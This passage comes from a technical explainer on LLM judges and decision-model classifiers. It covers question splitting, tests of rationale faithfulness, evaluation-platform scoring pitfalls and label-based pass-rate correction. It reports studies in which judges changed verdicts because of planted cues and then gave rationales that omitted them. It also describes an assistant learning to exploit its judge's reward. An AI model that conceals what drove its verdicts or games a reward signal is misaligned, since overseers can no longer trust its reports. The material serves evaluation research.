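Even when an attribution picks out a complete and relevant sentence, it doesn't show what rule connected that sentence to the verdict. Suppose "We will refund the second charge within ten days" gets a value of 1.5. The model may have responded to the promise that the customer will get her money soon, to any mention of a deadline, or to the words "refund" and "days" appearing in the same sentence.

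Editing the text can separate these possibilities. "We will refund the second charge within ten months" still has a deadline, but the money won't come soon. "We cannot refund the second charge within ten days" keeps both words but withdraws the promise. If P(yes) falls sharply for the second edit but not the first, the model is sensitive to the refusal but apparently not to the length of the wait.

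Each edit eliminates some of the rules the model might be following, but edits can't narrow them to one, because countless rules give the same verdicts on any finite set of replies. The manager doesn't need to know the exact rule, though. If the desk's policy is that refunds must arrive within two weeks, the manager can test replies with refund periods from one day to six months to see whether the model follows that policy closely enough.

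### Splitting one question into several

The manager can also write part of the rule by replacing the question of whether the reply resolves the request with three narrower questions. These are whether the reply promises a refund, whether it identifies the right charge and whether it says when the money will arrive. The program sends the reply only if the model's probabilities for all three are above 0.5. If a reply gets 0.96, 0.91 and 0.12, the program can show the employee that it held the reply because the model gave a low probability that it says when the money will arrive.

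When a program combines a classifier's answers by a fixed rule, the rule fully explains how they were combined, since the program did nothing else. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses such a rule to rate how urgent official communications are. For example, an injunction against the institution means at least level 3, and a deadline in hours means level 4. A model that rates urgency directly may recognise both and still combine them wrongly. With the rule in code, anyone can check how the program combined them. *Jev in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar program for AI agents. Before an agent runs a command, the program uses Jev to judge whether the command is destructive, leaks data or goes beyond the user's request, and how serious its effects might be. It then compares each number with a threshold.

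Splitting may also reduce errors. Tech Trenches reports that one engineer tested it on 130 shell commands. Asking separate questions and combining the answers in code cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. If these are percentages of the harmless commands, false positives could have fallen from 8 to 1 among 55 commands, or from 16 to 2 among 110. The account is second-hand, and the engineer built the test by hand and didn't try the same procedure with another classifier or an LLM. The result is a reason to try splitting, but it doesn't show how much other developers would gain or whether the stricter procedure let more dangerous commands through.

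If the three questions about a reply each get 0.9, multiplying them gives 0.73 as the probability that all three answers are yes, but this is right only if the answers are independent. If the same replies tend to fail all three questions, the true figure could be as high as 0.9, and if different replies fail each question, it could be as low as 0.7. The individual probabilities may also be inconsistent. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) cites a study in which Jev gave unequal probabilities to the six faces of a fair die.

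In some models, the narrow questions also affect one another when a developer sends them together. In Delaunay's tests, adding a Choice question to the same request changed 11.7% of the smallest model's yes/no verdicts. A larger model from the same family changed almost none of its verdicts, but one with 27 billion parameters changed 16.9% of its verdicts on a smaller set of texts. The second question was usually the one affected, because these models read a request from start to finish. Adding an unrelated question about whether the text was in English had little effect. Delaunay therefore recommends asking important questions separately, or at least putting them first.

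The program's explanation also stops at the narrow answers. It can show that it held the reply because "Does it say when the money will arrive?" got 0.12, but not why the model returned 0.12 for a reply that promises the money "by the end of next week". The manager can go back to editing the reply, now with fewer possible reasons to test. If changing "by the end of next week" to "by 16 October" raises P(yes) to 0.94, the low score was probably due to the missing calendar date, and the manager can reword the question to accept either wording.

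## Whether the written reasons of LLM judges are faithful

An LLM judge can give a written reason, or rationale, with its verdict. Reading a rationale takes less effort than editing replies to find a decision model's reasons, but it may not show what decided the verdict. For the reply about the double charge, a judge might write: "Yes. The reply promises to refund the second charge within ten days, which is within the desk's two-week limit." This rationale is specific and easy to follow, but the judge generated it token by token like any other text, and could have written the same sentence if the polite tone had decided the verdict. What a rationale can reveal depends partly on whether the judge wrote it before or after the verdict, or whether another model wrote it.

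### Before the verdict, after it or from another model

A reason that a judge writes before its verdict can affect that verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares judges that first wrote a detailed explanation with the same judges told to return only a verdict. Their verdicts were generally less consistent without the explanation. One measure of consistency was whether the answer that scored higher when the answers were scored separately also won a direct comparison.

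Writing the reasons therefore makes a difference, but their content may not be what matters, because the extra text also gives the model more computation before it answers. A judge may also lean towards yes from the start and then write a reason that fits. At best, a reason written before the verdict shows the steps that led to it.

Other judges give the verdict first. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for analysing the security of mobile networks, has its judge output four scores and then a short paragraph of reasons, because its developers didn't want the reasons to influence the scores. The paragraph therefore can't have caused the scores. It could still explain them correctly, since the same model wrote both from the same material. But the scores were also part of the model's input when it wrote the paragraph, so the paragraph may only be a justification of them. The models in the experiment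 by Wagner and colleagues wrote an assessment in favour of any answer on the premise that it was correct.

A developer can also send the reply and Jev's verdict to an LLM and ask it why Jev returned yes. The LLM has no access to Jev's logits or internal values, so its explanation is a guess until someone tests it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, raise this problem for older systems, in which a separate model learned to explain a classifier from explanations written by people who had no insight into the classifier either.

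A well-written rationale can still be unfaithful or accompany a bad verdict. *Order Matters* (2026) tested two models as judges of image sequences. The model whose rationales were closer to the reference explanations gave scores that correlated less well with the reference scores. Training that model on rationales from Google's Gemini improved its scoring but left the quality of its explanations essentially unchanged.

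### Planting a cue

The usual test of a rationale comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They added cues to questions to push a model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the cues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Both studies found that models often followed a cue without mentioning it.

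To run the test at the support desk, the manager sends the judge the same reply twice, once with the note "written by a senior employee" and once with the note "written by a trainee". If the verdict stays the same, the manager learns nothing about the rationale. If the verdict changes, and repeated runs rule out chance, the note affected it, and a rationale that mentions only the refund leaves this out.

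Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six LLM judges, all now old. Each judge compared two responses to the same prompt and gave its choice, then a brief reason. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added an invented label after each response, for example that it was written in 2025 or in 1950, and then swapped the two labels.

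They measured how far the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first response, and how many of the rationales mentioned the label. Some of their results:

| Judge | Label | Material | Shift in choices (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
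| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

A shift of 30 points means the swap changed the verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. GPT-4o did not mention the dates in any of its rationales for these pairs. One could defend a preference for recent answers to factual questions, but the dates would then have been an obvious reason to give.

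Gemma's result shows the opposite problem. A quarter of its rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the labels didn't change how often it chose the first response. A mention is therefore no proof that the cue mattered. (The measure is a net figure, so a shift of zero could also hide changes in both directions that cancelled out.)

### Rationales that change with the labels

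*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked at the verdict and the wording of the rationale together. It tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a new collection of 1,000 summaries. In most experiments, the judge compared two summaries that one LLM had written as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality.

The judges saw these pairs under five conditions. In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In the next two, labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to older summarising software, either in the supposedly true order or swapped. The fourth used official-looking badges that carried no information. In the last, the judge gave a verdict under the swapped labels, then received the "true" labels and could revise its verdict.

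After this reveal, judges that gave a direct verdict with a short explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Judges told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency still changed it in 76% to 82% of cases. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% under a procedure that fixes the evidence before scoring. The judge first writes notes with quotations on each criterion, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and bases its verdict on the scores.

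Part of this improvement could come from ties. With the evidence locked, the judges called 82% to 94% of the blind pairs a tie, and a judge that sees no difference has less to revise. But judges with the list of criteria also called roughly 71% to 84% of cases a tie and still changed most of their verdicts after the reveal, so ties can't explain the whole difference. More seriously, none of the five conditions includes a second question without new labels, so some of the changes may be a reaction to being asked again.

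Explanations also changed when verdicts didn't. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations under the swapped labels with those from the blind condition, using only pairs that got the same verdict in both. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible, the average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81. These values are suspiciously large, because by the paper's formula they correspond to cosine similarities (a standard measure of likeness in meaning) of −0.5 to −0.62, which would be very unusual for two texts about the same summaries.

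The new wording noticeably favoured the label in explanations from Mistral and Llama, but rarely did in those from the other three models. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and results from such small models reveal little about the best current judges. The paper is good evidence that a rationale can change while the verdict stays the same, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

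The researchers treat stability under changed labels as a necessary condition for a reliable explanation. This condition is too strict for faithfulness. A judge that wrote "I chose the first summary because its label says that an LLM wrote it" would be unstable and poor at judging, but its explanation could still be faithful.

### What an omitted cue shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the cue test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, so a rationale may omit the cue and still describe other steps correctly.

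They first repeated the test with three small open models on multiple-choice questions. One cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. When a cue changed the answer, the written reasoning did not mention the cue in at least 80% of cases. They then had each model answer the same question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor was close to 90%. For the other two, it stayed below 50%. With less direct cues, such as black squares beside the suggested answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

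A manager can use this finding by collecting several rationales from the judge for the same reply, since one may mention a cue that the others omit. But this doesn't help an employee who receives only one rationale.

Their strongest argument concerns what the reasoning does. Suppose a judge's P(yes) for a support reply is 0.40 after the reasoning it writes when there is no note about the author. With the note "written by a senior employee", it writes more favourable reasoning that doesn't mention the note. The manager can then combine the parts in new ways:

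| Note in the input | Reasoning before the verdict | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the note | 0.40 |
| Yes | Written without the note | 0.50 |
| No | Written with the note | 0.75 |

Adding only the note raises P(yes) by 0.10, which is the note's direct effect. Inserting only the new reasoning raises P(yes) by 0.35, so much of the note's influence passes through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that didn't mention the professor cue, yet they found such indirect effects for all three small models, so the reasoning did influence the answers.

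This argument only partly defends the rationale. In the example, the favourable text does produce the yes, but the author's rank produced the favourable text. An employee who reads the rationale learns about the last part of the process but not what started it. If the employee wants to know whether rank matters at this desk, the omission is just as harmful whether we call the rationale unfaithful or incomplete. The argument also doesn't apply to a judge that gives its verdict first, because text written after the verdict can't affect it.

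In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that faithfulness tests that edit the input suit language models. The same model can give different answers to identical requests, and a change as small as a comma can alter the result. A model may also keep its answer when the edit removes every word that should support it, because it relies on what it learned in training.

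Repeated runs and several wordings can deal with the first two problems. The researchers concede that the last one can count as evidence against an explanation. If a rationale attributes the verdict to certain words and the verdict stays the same without them, the rationale may be wrong. This evidence is not conclusive, because the verdict would also stay the same if another sentence was enough to produce it.

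Madsen and colleagues avoid planted cues by asking the model for a claim they can test directly. At the support desk, the manager would ask the judge to make the smallest edit that would turn its yes into a no, then send the edited reply in a new session. If the verdict is still yes, the judge was wrong about its own behaviour. The models they tested are several generations old, and the results varied by task. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters passed this kind of test on film reviews but failed it on the other three tasks, so a pass on one kind of question is little evidence that a judge's explanations will be faithful on another.

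### Predicting the next verdict

Cue tests are also limited because they only work when the cue changes the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that this happens less often as models improve, so a strong judge could pass because the cue never changed its verdict. The paper's test, which is based on predicting the model's answers to similar inputs, gives more favourable results.

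The study used 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from areas such as health and employment. Five other models made the predictions about the second case in each pair. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

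For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. Their explanations were useful, but even the best left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One such case was a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead again.

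The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The other models' explanations thus provided about 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own.

The small advantage of a model's own explanation suggests that language models have some access to the processes behind their answers, which Herrewijnen and colleagues deny. Part of that advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that some of the models wrote before answering. But most of the predictive value came from something an outside model could also supply, probably a sensible guess about how a language model would treat the case.

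### Another model's account of a classifier

That result is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants an LLM to explain Jev's verdicts. But the outside models in the study were explaining other language models, which may work in much the same way as they do. We don't yet know whether an LLM can infer equally well what a decision model relied on, and the manager would have to test each explanation by editing the reply.

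Language models can explain a decision much more faithfully when they see what it was based on. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had models explain denials by rule systems, such as the eligibility rules for US public housing. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. On denials that had several reasons, 97% of explanations by the open model Gemma-4-31B passed when it saw the rules, but only 58% passed when it saw just the request and the decision. For public housing, the share fell from 100% to 15%. An LLM that explains Jev's verdict also sees only the input and the verdict, and Jev has no written rules to show it.

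A developer can give the LLM an attribution instead and ask it to put the numbers into words. Suppose tests on the reply about the double charge assign +1.5 to the refund promise and −0.4 to brevity. If the LLM writes that both helped, it has reversed the sign for brevity. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a program that catches such errors by extracting each factor's rank, direction and value from the text and comparing them with the table of attributions. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) also checks that the contributions in the text add up to the stated estimate and that every number comes from the original calculation.

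Developers can't assume that a well-designed system will pass. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a system built to explain credit-risk predictions in the way the research literature recommends, and reports that the system failed a minimal check of this kind. The paper notes that readers prefer written explanations to tables of numbers, which makes an error in the text more harmful than one in the table.

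Even an explanation that matches the table perfectly will repeat any mistake in the table.

### A rationale as a justification

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a second use for a rationale, as an argument that a person can evaluate without knowing how the judge reached its verdict. The manager who reads that the reply "promises to refund the second charge within ten days, which is within the desk's two-week limit" can check that the reply makes that promise and that the desk's rules set that limit. If both are true, the sentence supports the verdict.

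Suppose the manager makes this check, finds both, and then tests the same judge with notes about the author:

| Input | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply, "written by a senior employee" | Yes | It promises a refund within ten days, which is within the two-week limit. |
| Original reply, "written by a trainee" | No | It doesn't apologise for the mistake. |
| Reply without the promise, "written by a senior employee" | Yes | It is polite and clear. |

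The judge's original rationale now looks like a poor account of its behaviour, because the author's rank changed the verdict and the judge returned yes even without the promise. But the original reply does contain the promise, and ten days is less than two weeks, so the manager can still send it for the reason the judge gave. The manager can't, however, rely on the judge to stop a reply that lacks a promise.

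The rationale for the "no" is just as easy to check. It is true that the reply doesn't apologise, but that doesn't justify holding the reply back if no desk rule requires an apology. The employee can point this out without knowing what effect the note had.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right for actions that depend on how the judge works, such as trusting it with the next hundred replies or rewording its question to correct a fault, but the warning is too strong for the decision to send this one reply, which depends only on the reply and the rule.

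A rationale is useful as a justification only if it is specific enough to check. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies this standard to judges that compare two answers. A rationale passes if it names a real and substantive flaw in the rejected answer or a strength that the chosen answer has and the other lacks. "Answer A is more complete" fails because it doesn't identify anything missing from the other answer.

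A rationale can pass this check and still be one-sided. If the reply promises the refund in time but names the wrong charge, a rationale that cites only the time limit is true but supports the wrong verdict. To justify a yes, the rationale has to cover every rule the reply must meet. Citing one broken rule is enough to justify a no, but it may not tell the employee everything that needs fixing.

Arunkumar studied this last problem. In one of his examples, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model cited only the assets when explaining the denial. The explanation is correct, but a family that reduces its assets and reapplies will be denied again because of the home.

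He then had three LLM judges rate 2,800 explanations of denials by 20 models, scoring each from 1 to 5 on several questions. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that could lead to a different decision from those that couldn't (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). They also only weakly predicted whether an explanation named a rule that had caused the denial (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

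The judges did much better when asked whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The explanations were for decisions made by exact rules, not by the judges, so these figures don't measure how faithfully judges explain their own verdicts. They do show that a second judge's approval of a rationale means little unless the manager knows which question that judge was asked.

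The simplest remedy Arunkumar tested was to ask for every rule that caused the denial. For the 14 open models with the most room to improve, this raised by 14 to 61 percentage points the share of explanations that could lead to a different decision. An LLM judge of support replies, given the same instruction, might tell the employee that the reply names the wrong charge and gives no date, so that the employee doesn't correct one fault only to have the reply rejected for the other.

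## What evaluation platforms lose without reasons, and when to ask for them

A manager checking one reply can read the judge's rationale and compare it with the desk's rules. Nobody has time to do that for thousands of replies a day, so software adds up the verdicts instead. An evaluation platform is a program that logs each run of an AI application, such as a request and its response, and stores verdicts beside the log. Suppose the support desk's manager now lets an AI assistant draft most replies. For each draft, a platform asks a judge the same question as before: "Does this reply resolve the request?"

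Evaluation platforms adopted decision models quickly. The changelog of Langfuse, one such platform, records support for Jev on 22 September 2026, a week after the model's release. Support for OpenAI's decision model followed on 7 October, and for one from Google later. Arize's index page *LLM As A Judge* lists four articles about Jev that the company, a rival of Langfuse, published between 18 and 24 September. Both companies had designed their platforms with room for a written reason, which these models don't supply.

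### Label, score and explanation

Arize's *Anatomy of an Evaluator* describes three outputs. The label is the verdict in words, such as "correct". The score is a number that stands for the label, usually 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The explanation is a paragraph on why the judge chose the label. Explanations are off by default, although Arize recommends them for almost every evaluator. Langfuse's *Scores* lists a name, a value and a data type as required for each verdict, and a comment as optional. Both platforms therefore accept a verdict without a reason and raise no error.

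Evaluation platforms do nearly all their calculations with the score. Arize mentions averages over the last 24 hours, weighted combinations of several evaluators, and filters that find every run with a score below 0.5. A code sample from Datadog averages an evaluator's scores. Langfuse's customers can set an alert on a score that pages the on-call engineer.

Developers also compare versions of an application by their scores. Langfuse distinguishes offline evaluation, which runs a new version on a fixed set of test cases before release, from online evaluation, which scores live traffic afterwards.

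### A score column that never falls below one half

Decision models don't always fill the score column the way these calculations assume. Arize's *Jev-as-a-judge*, the documentation for an experimental feature, defines the score separately for each question type. The score is the confidence in the winning answer for a yes/no question, the confidence in the selected option for a Choice question, and the position on the rubric's levels for a Score question. In the page's example, a question named "resolves_request" returns true at 69%.

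Suppose the judge has assessed five replies:

| Reply | Label | Score in the column | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | false | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | false | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | true | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 60% true | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The dashboard's 0.84 is the judge's average confidence in its own verdicts. Only three of the five replies passed, and the other two received fail verdicts given with high confidence. A manager who sees the average could easily mistake it for a pass rate of 84%.

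The 60% pass rate counts the doubtful fifth reply as a full pass, while the average P(yes) of 0.52 counts it as 0.6 of a good reply and each failure as 0.1. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the average P(yes) estimates the share of replies that actually resolve the request.

If the assistant breaks down the next day and all five replies get the verdict "false" with a score of 0.95, the average score rises from 0.84 to 0.95. An alert for a falling score would not go off. A filter for scores below 0.5 would find nothing on either day, because the more probable of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

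The developer can easily fix this by averaging the labels as ones and zeros, or by recovering P(yes), which means keeping the score when the label is true and subtracting it from 1 when the label is false. Arize also lets customers connect an evaluator that runs on their own server, and gives Jev as an example. The example code maps Jev's probability to a label and a score, so the developer can store P(yes) from the start.

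These calculations take "confidence" to mean the probability of the verdict. That is probably correct, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev returns no separate confidence for yes/no questions. A developer can check by looking for yes/no scores below 0.5 in a large batch. If there are any, the column must hold something else, perhaps the rescaled version that runs from 0 to 1.

Averaging different types of questions together makes the problem worse. If a reply is marked "false" for resolving the request, with 0.9 confidence, and gets a 3 for politeness, the average is 1.95, which measures nothing. A written reason would not correct any of these averages, but it would make the mistake easier to notice. A manager who opened a reply with a score of 0.9 might read that the refund was missing.

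### Sorting failures by cause

Suppose 200 of the day's 1,000 drafts fail, and the assistant's developer wants to know what to fix first. Perhaps 120 of the failed drafts give no refund date, 50 name the wrong charge and 30 answer in the wrong language. A decision model returns "false" for all 200, with numbers that may well be the same for all three faults.

AI Engineer (2024) summarises a talk in which Aparna Dhinakaran of Arize opened a logged run that an LLM judge had flagged for an incorrect function call. A customer of an online shop had asked about current promotions for a Samsung phone. The judge explained that the application had run a product search in response to a question about promotions. The application had a function for promotions but had not selected it. From this explanation, the developer knew to repair the step that selects functions and could leave the search and the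 wording of the answer alone.

Arize overstates the need for explanations when it says that a developer can't know why a run was labeled "hallucination" without one. The log of the Samsung case contained both the request and the function call, so a developer who read the two would have found the same fault. Arize's own index lists an article on a tool that finds some failures in such logs without an LLM judge. The explanation did save the developer the search. At two minutes each, reading through 200 failures would take nearly seven hours.

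A developer can do some of the sorting at a decision model's price by splitting the question into narrower ones, but only for faults they thought of. If no question covers language, the 30 drafts in the wrong language will only fail the general question, or pass it if the judge doesn't check language. An LLM judge might write "The customer wrote in English, but the reply is in German" without being asked about language.

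People who read logs find unexpected faults too. The Pragmatic Engineer describes how the team behind the AI product NurtureBoss began its error analysis by systematically reviewing conversation logs. A decision model can at least reduce the reading by selecting which logs to review. The team should also read some logs that passed, since the model may have missed faults in them.

### A judge that reads the wrong text

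A judge can also fail because the developer connected it to the wrong part of the log. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example from an application that plans trips. One run contains three strands of messages, in order: a safety check that returns only the customer's intention and a budget of 2,000 dollars, the main assistant's work, and the work of a helper that drafts the itinerary. A judge of whole runs reads the first strand by default, so it would assess the safety check instead of the answer.

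If the question is whether the answer contains a workable itinerary, nearly every run will fail. An LLM judge would probably write that the text contains only an intention and a budget, and the developer would see the mistake after reading one or two rationales. A decision model would return only "no" with high confidence. The developer might notice that a failure rate near 100% is implausible, or might spend a day trying to improve an assistant that was working correctly.

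Evaluating the wrong text is more dangerous when that text passes. If the developer asks whether the answer is free of insults, the safety check's two lines will pass every time. The dashboard would show 100%, with high confidence, even though nobody was checking the assistant's answers.

Developers have other protections besides a rationale. Langfuse logs every LLM judge's run, so the developer can look up the text the judge received. Arize advises developers to add a label such as "insufficient_evidence" for cases where the judge may not have enough information to decide. A decision model could choose such a label when the text contains no answer to assess, but only if it detects that the answer is missing.

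A judge may also receive the right text but misread the criterion. The manager counts a request as resolved once the desk has promised a refund, while the judge counts it only once the customer has the money. A rationale such as "the money has not arrived yet" would expose the difference at once. With numbers alone, the manager would have to compare the failures with human labels, notice that promised refunds always fail, and edit a reply to test the suspicion.

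### Alerts, and the judge that changed overnight

An alert shows that the pass rate has fallen from 90% to 70%, but the engineer on call still has to find out why. The assistant may have become worse, customers may have started asking harder questions, or the judge may have changed.

It is easy to forget that the model behind an evaluator can change. Arize's Jev feature always uses the latest version of Jev. On Langfuse, when someone updates a project's default model, every LLM judge that uses the default switches to the new one. PromptQL instead advises fixing the model version, testing a new one before adopting it, and approving changes to a question's wording like any other policy change. A customer who wants a fixed version of Jev on Arize would probably need an evaluator on their own server.

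To find out whether the judge changed, the engineer can keep a few hundred old replies with their verdicts and have the judge grade the replies again. The texts are the same, so a large change in the verdicts must come from the judge, its settings or its random variation. This check needs no reasons or labels, because it only compares the judge's new verdicts with its earlier ones.

If the judge hasn't changed, reasons become useful. If twenty rationales mentioned a missing order number, the engineer would know to check the connection to the order database. Without the rationales, the engineer has to read the failed replies.

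### Verdicts as rewards

Some developers feed verdicts back into the system that produced the text. A training algorithm that uses verdicts as rewards works only with numbers, so it doesn't need reasons, but it does need the right number. An assistant trained on Arize's score column for a yes/no question would receive a higher reward for a confident failure (0.95) than for a doubtful pass (0.6).

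Even with P(yes) as the reward, the assistant may learn to get high scores from the judge without helping customers. The small classifier that checked replies for a date and a polite tone gave both the same weight. If polite phrases are easier to produce than correct dates, training will favour the phrases, and the average reward will rise while customers still don't know when their money will arrive.

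A developer could notice the problem if the rationales keep praising the tone, but LLM judges' rationales often omit what influenced the verdict. A better check is to have people label replies from before and after training. If the average P(yes) rose from 0.60 to 0.80 while the share of replies that people labeled good stayed at 60%, the assistant has learned to exploit the judge.

Reasons matter more when a developer or another language model rewrites the assistant's instructions. Given 200 fail verdicts without reasons, the reviser can only try changes and keep those that raise the pass rate. If 120 comments mention missing dates, the obvious change is to tell the assistant to include a date.

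### Correcting a pass rate with labels

Reasons are no help with the plainest question about a dashboard, which is how many replies are actually good. Suppose the judge passes 80% of replies. On a sample labelled by raters, its sensitivity was 0.95 and its specificity 0.70, so it passed 95% of the good replies but also 30% of the bad ones. With g as the true share of good replies, the observed pass rate is

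0.95g + 0.30(1 − g) = 0.80

Solving for g gives 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. In general,

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Out of 1,000 replies, about 769 would be good and 231 bad. The judge passes 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, for a total of 800. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but 69 customers would still get a bad reply.

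The result is only as good as the labels. If the specificity of 0.70 comes from 50 bad replies, its 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and that alone means the true pass rate could be anywhere from 71% to 81%. The formula can also give impossible results. A judge that passes 30% of bad replies should never have a pass rate below 30%, so an observed 25% would mean the error rates have changed or the sample was too small to measure them.

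The calculation needs counts of the bad replies the judge caught and the good ones it passed. Langfuse recommends pass/fail verdicts over scales partly because a team can make these counts, whereas no similar test shows whether a score of 7 was right. Offsets and rank correlations only partly test a scale.

Comparisons between versions need the same correction. Suppose the current assistant has a pass rate of 80% and a new version gets 84%. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, the true rates are 77% and 83%, so the judge's errors made the improvement look smaller than it is. But suppose the new version writes more politely, and the judge passes half of its bad replies because they are polite. With that specificity of 0.50, an observed 84% corresponds to a true 76%, slightly worse than the current assistant's 77%. The developer can find this out only by labelling some of the new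 version's replies.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) builds on prediction-powered inference, another method, which doesn't require separate error rates. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average verdict on a large unlabelled set and adds the average of label minus verdict on a small labelled set. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled replies, and passes 82 of 100 labelled replies where the raters pass 79, the estimate is 80% minus 3 percentage points, or 77%. The full version gives the judge's contribution a weight between 0 and 1, so that an uninformative judge can't make the estimate much worse. The method also works with probabilities in place of verdicts.

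Divekar and Majumder used their version at Amazon to decide whether a language model should rewrite customers' searches in a shopping application in India, which had no team of raters. Many of the searches mixed Hindi and English. They compared the existing search with two ways of rewriting, using 100 searches labelled by people and about 8,400 labelled only by a model. A live test with some of the customers confirmed their choice.

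The size of the benefit from the unlabelled data is less clear. In a test on public data with 30 labelled searches, the standard error of the estimate was 4.45 percentage points with the labels alone and 3.67 with 3,000 additional searches judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model. With 60,000 additional searches it was 4.45 again, although more data should not make the estimate worse. The labels remove the bias, and the unlabelled data may add a real but small gain in precision.

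Labels can include reasons even if the judge's verdicts don't. Willison (2024) summarises a method by the consultant Hamel Husain, in which one subject expert decides, yes or no, whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and writes a critique explaining each answer. The yes/no answers give the developer something to measure against, and the critiques show what the expert cares about. For the support desk, 100 labels with critiques might reveal the rule about promised refunds before anyone writes the judge's question. They would also cost far less than a rationale for each of a million verdicts.

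### What people do with confidence and explanations

Platforms send doubtful verdicts to people, hoping they will correct the judge's mistakes. The evidence so far is mixed on whether people do this better when given a number, a reason or neither, and most of it predates decision models.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested how people react to explanations with no basis in the model. They gave 80 participants the lyrics and 20 seconds of music from each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, and asked whether the song had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a fake AI, whose accuracy the researchers had fixed at 50%, and could revise their answers. Half saw only the predictions. The other half also read an explanation by ChatGPT, which had to justify the prediction from a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

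Participants who read explanations were less likely to follow the AI and more critical of its performance, yet they reported more trust in it. This mismatch is a reason not to judge a rationale by whether reviewers say they like it.

Participants may have been able to see that some of the explanations were unfounded. One praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. A prediction alone gives readers no such claim to check. But the evidence for this interpretation is thin. The group given explanations was already more accurate before seeing them, getting 70% of songs right compared with 63%, so its members may have had more reason to rely on their own judgment. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the questionnaire on trust.

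The earlier experiments that Spillner and colleagues review also raise doubts about showing numbers. In one by Lai and colleagues, people performed best when they saw the AI's prediction with a statement of its accuracy, and did worse when they saw it with an explanation instead. This held even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. People seem to have followed the AI more whenever they saw any accuracy figure, which improved their results because the AI was better at the task than they were. The same habit would do harm where reviewers know more than the AI judge.

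Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust an AI but didn't improve their final decisions. The people and the AI made mistakes on the same cases, so a person who distrusted a doubtful prediction had no better answer to replace it with. A reviewer at the support desk is more useful if they can look up the order, which the judge never saw. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that an explanation helps only people who know enough to recognise bad reasoning. Another study in the review, by Eiband and colleagues, found that justifications containing no information could raise trust about as much as real ones.

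These results favour giving reviewers facts rather than arguments. PromptQL recommends showing the input, the answer and the probabilities, letting reviewers override a verdict with a reason, and keeping the queue short, because people approve everything in a long one. If a reviewer's labels will be used to test the judge, it is better to hide the verdict until the reviewer has answered. Otherwise the labels may agree with the judge only because the reviewer saw its verdict first.

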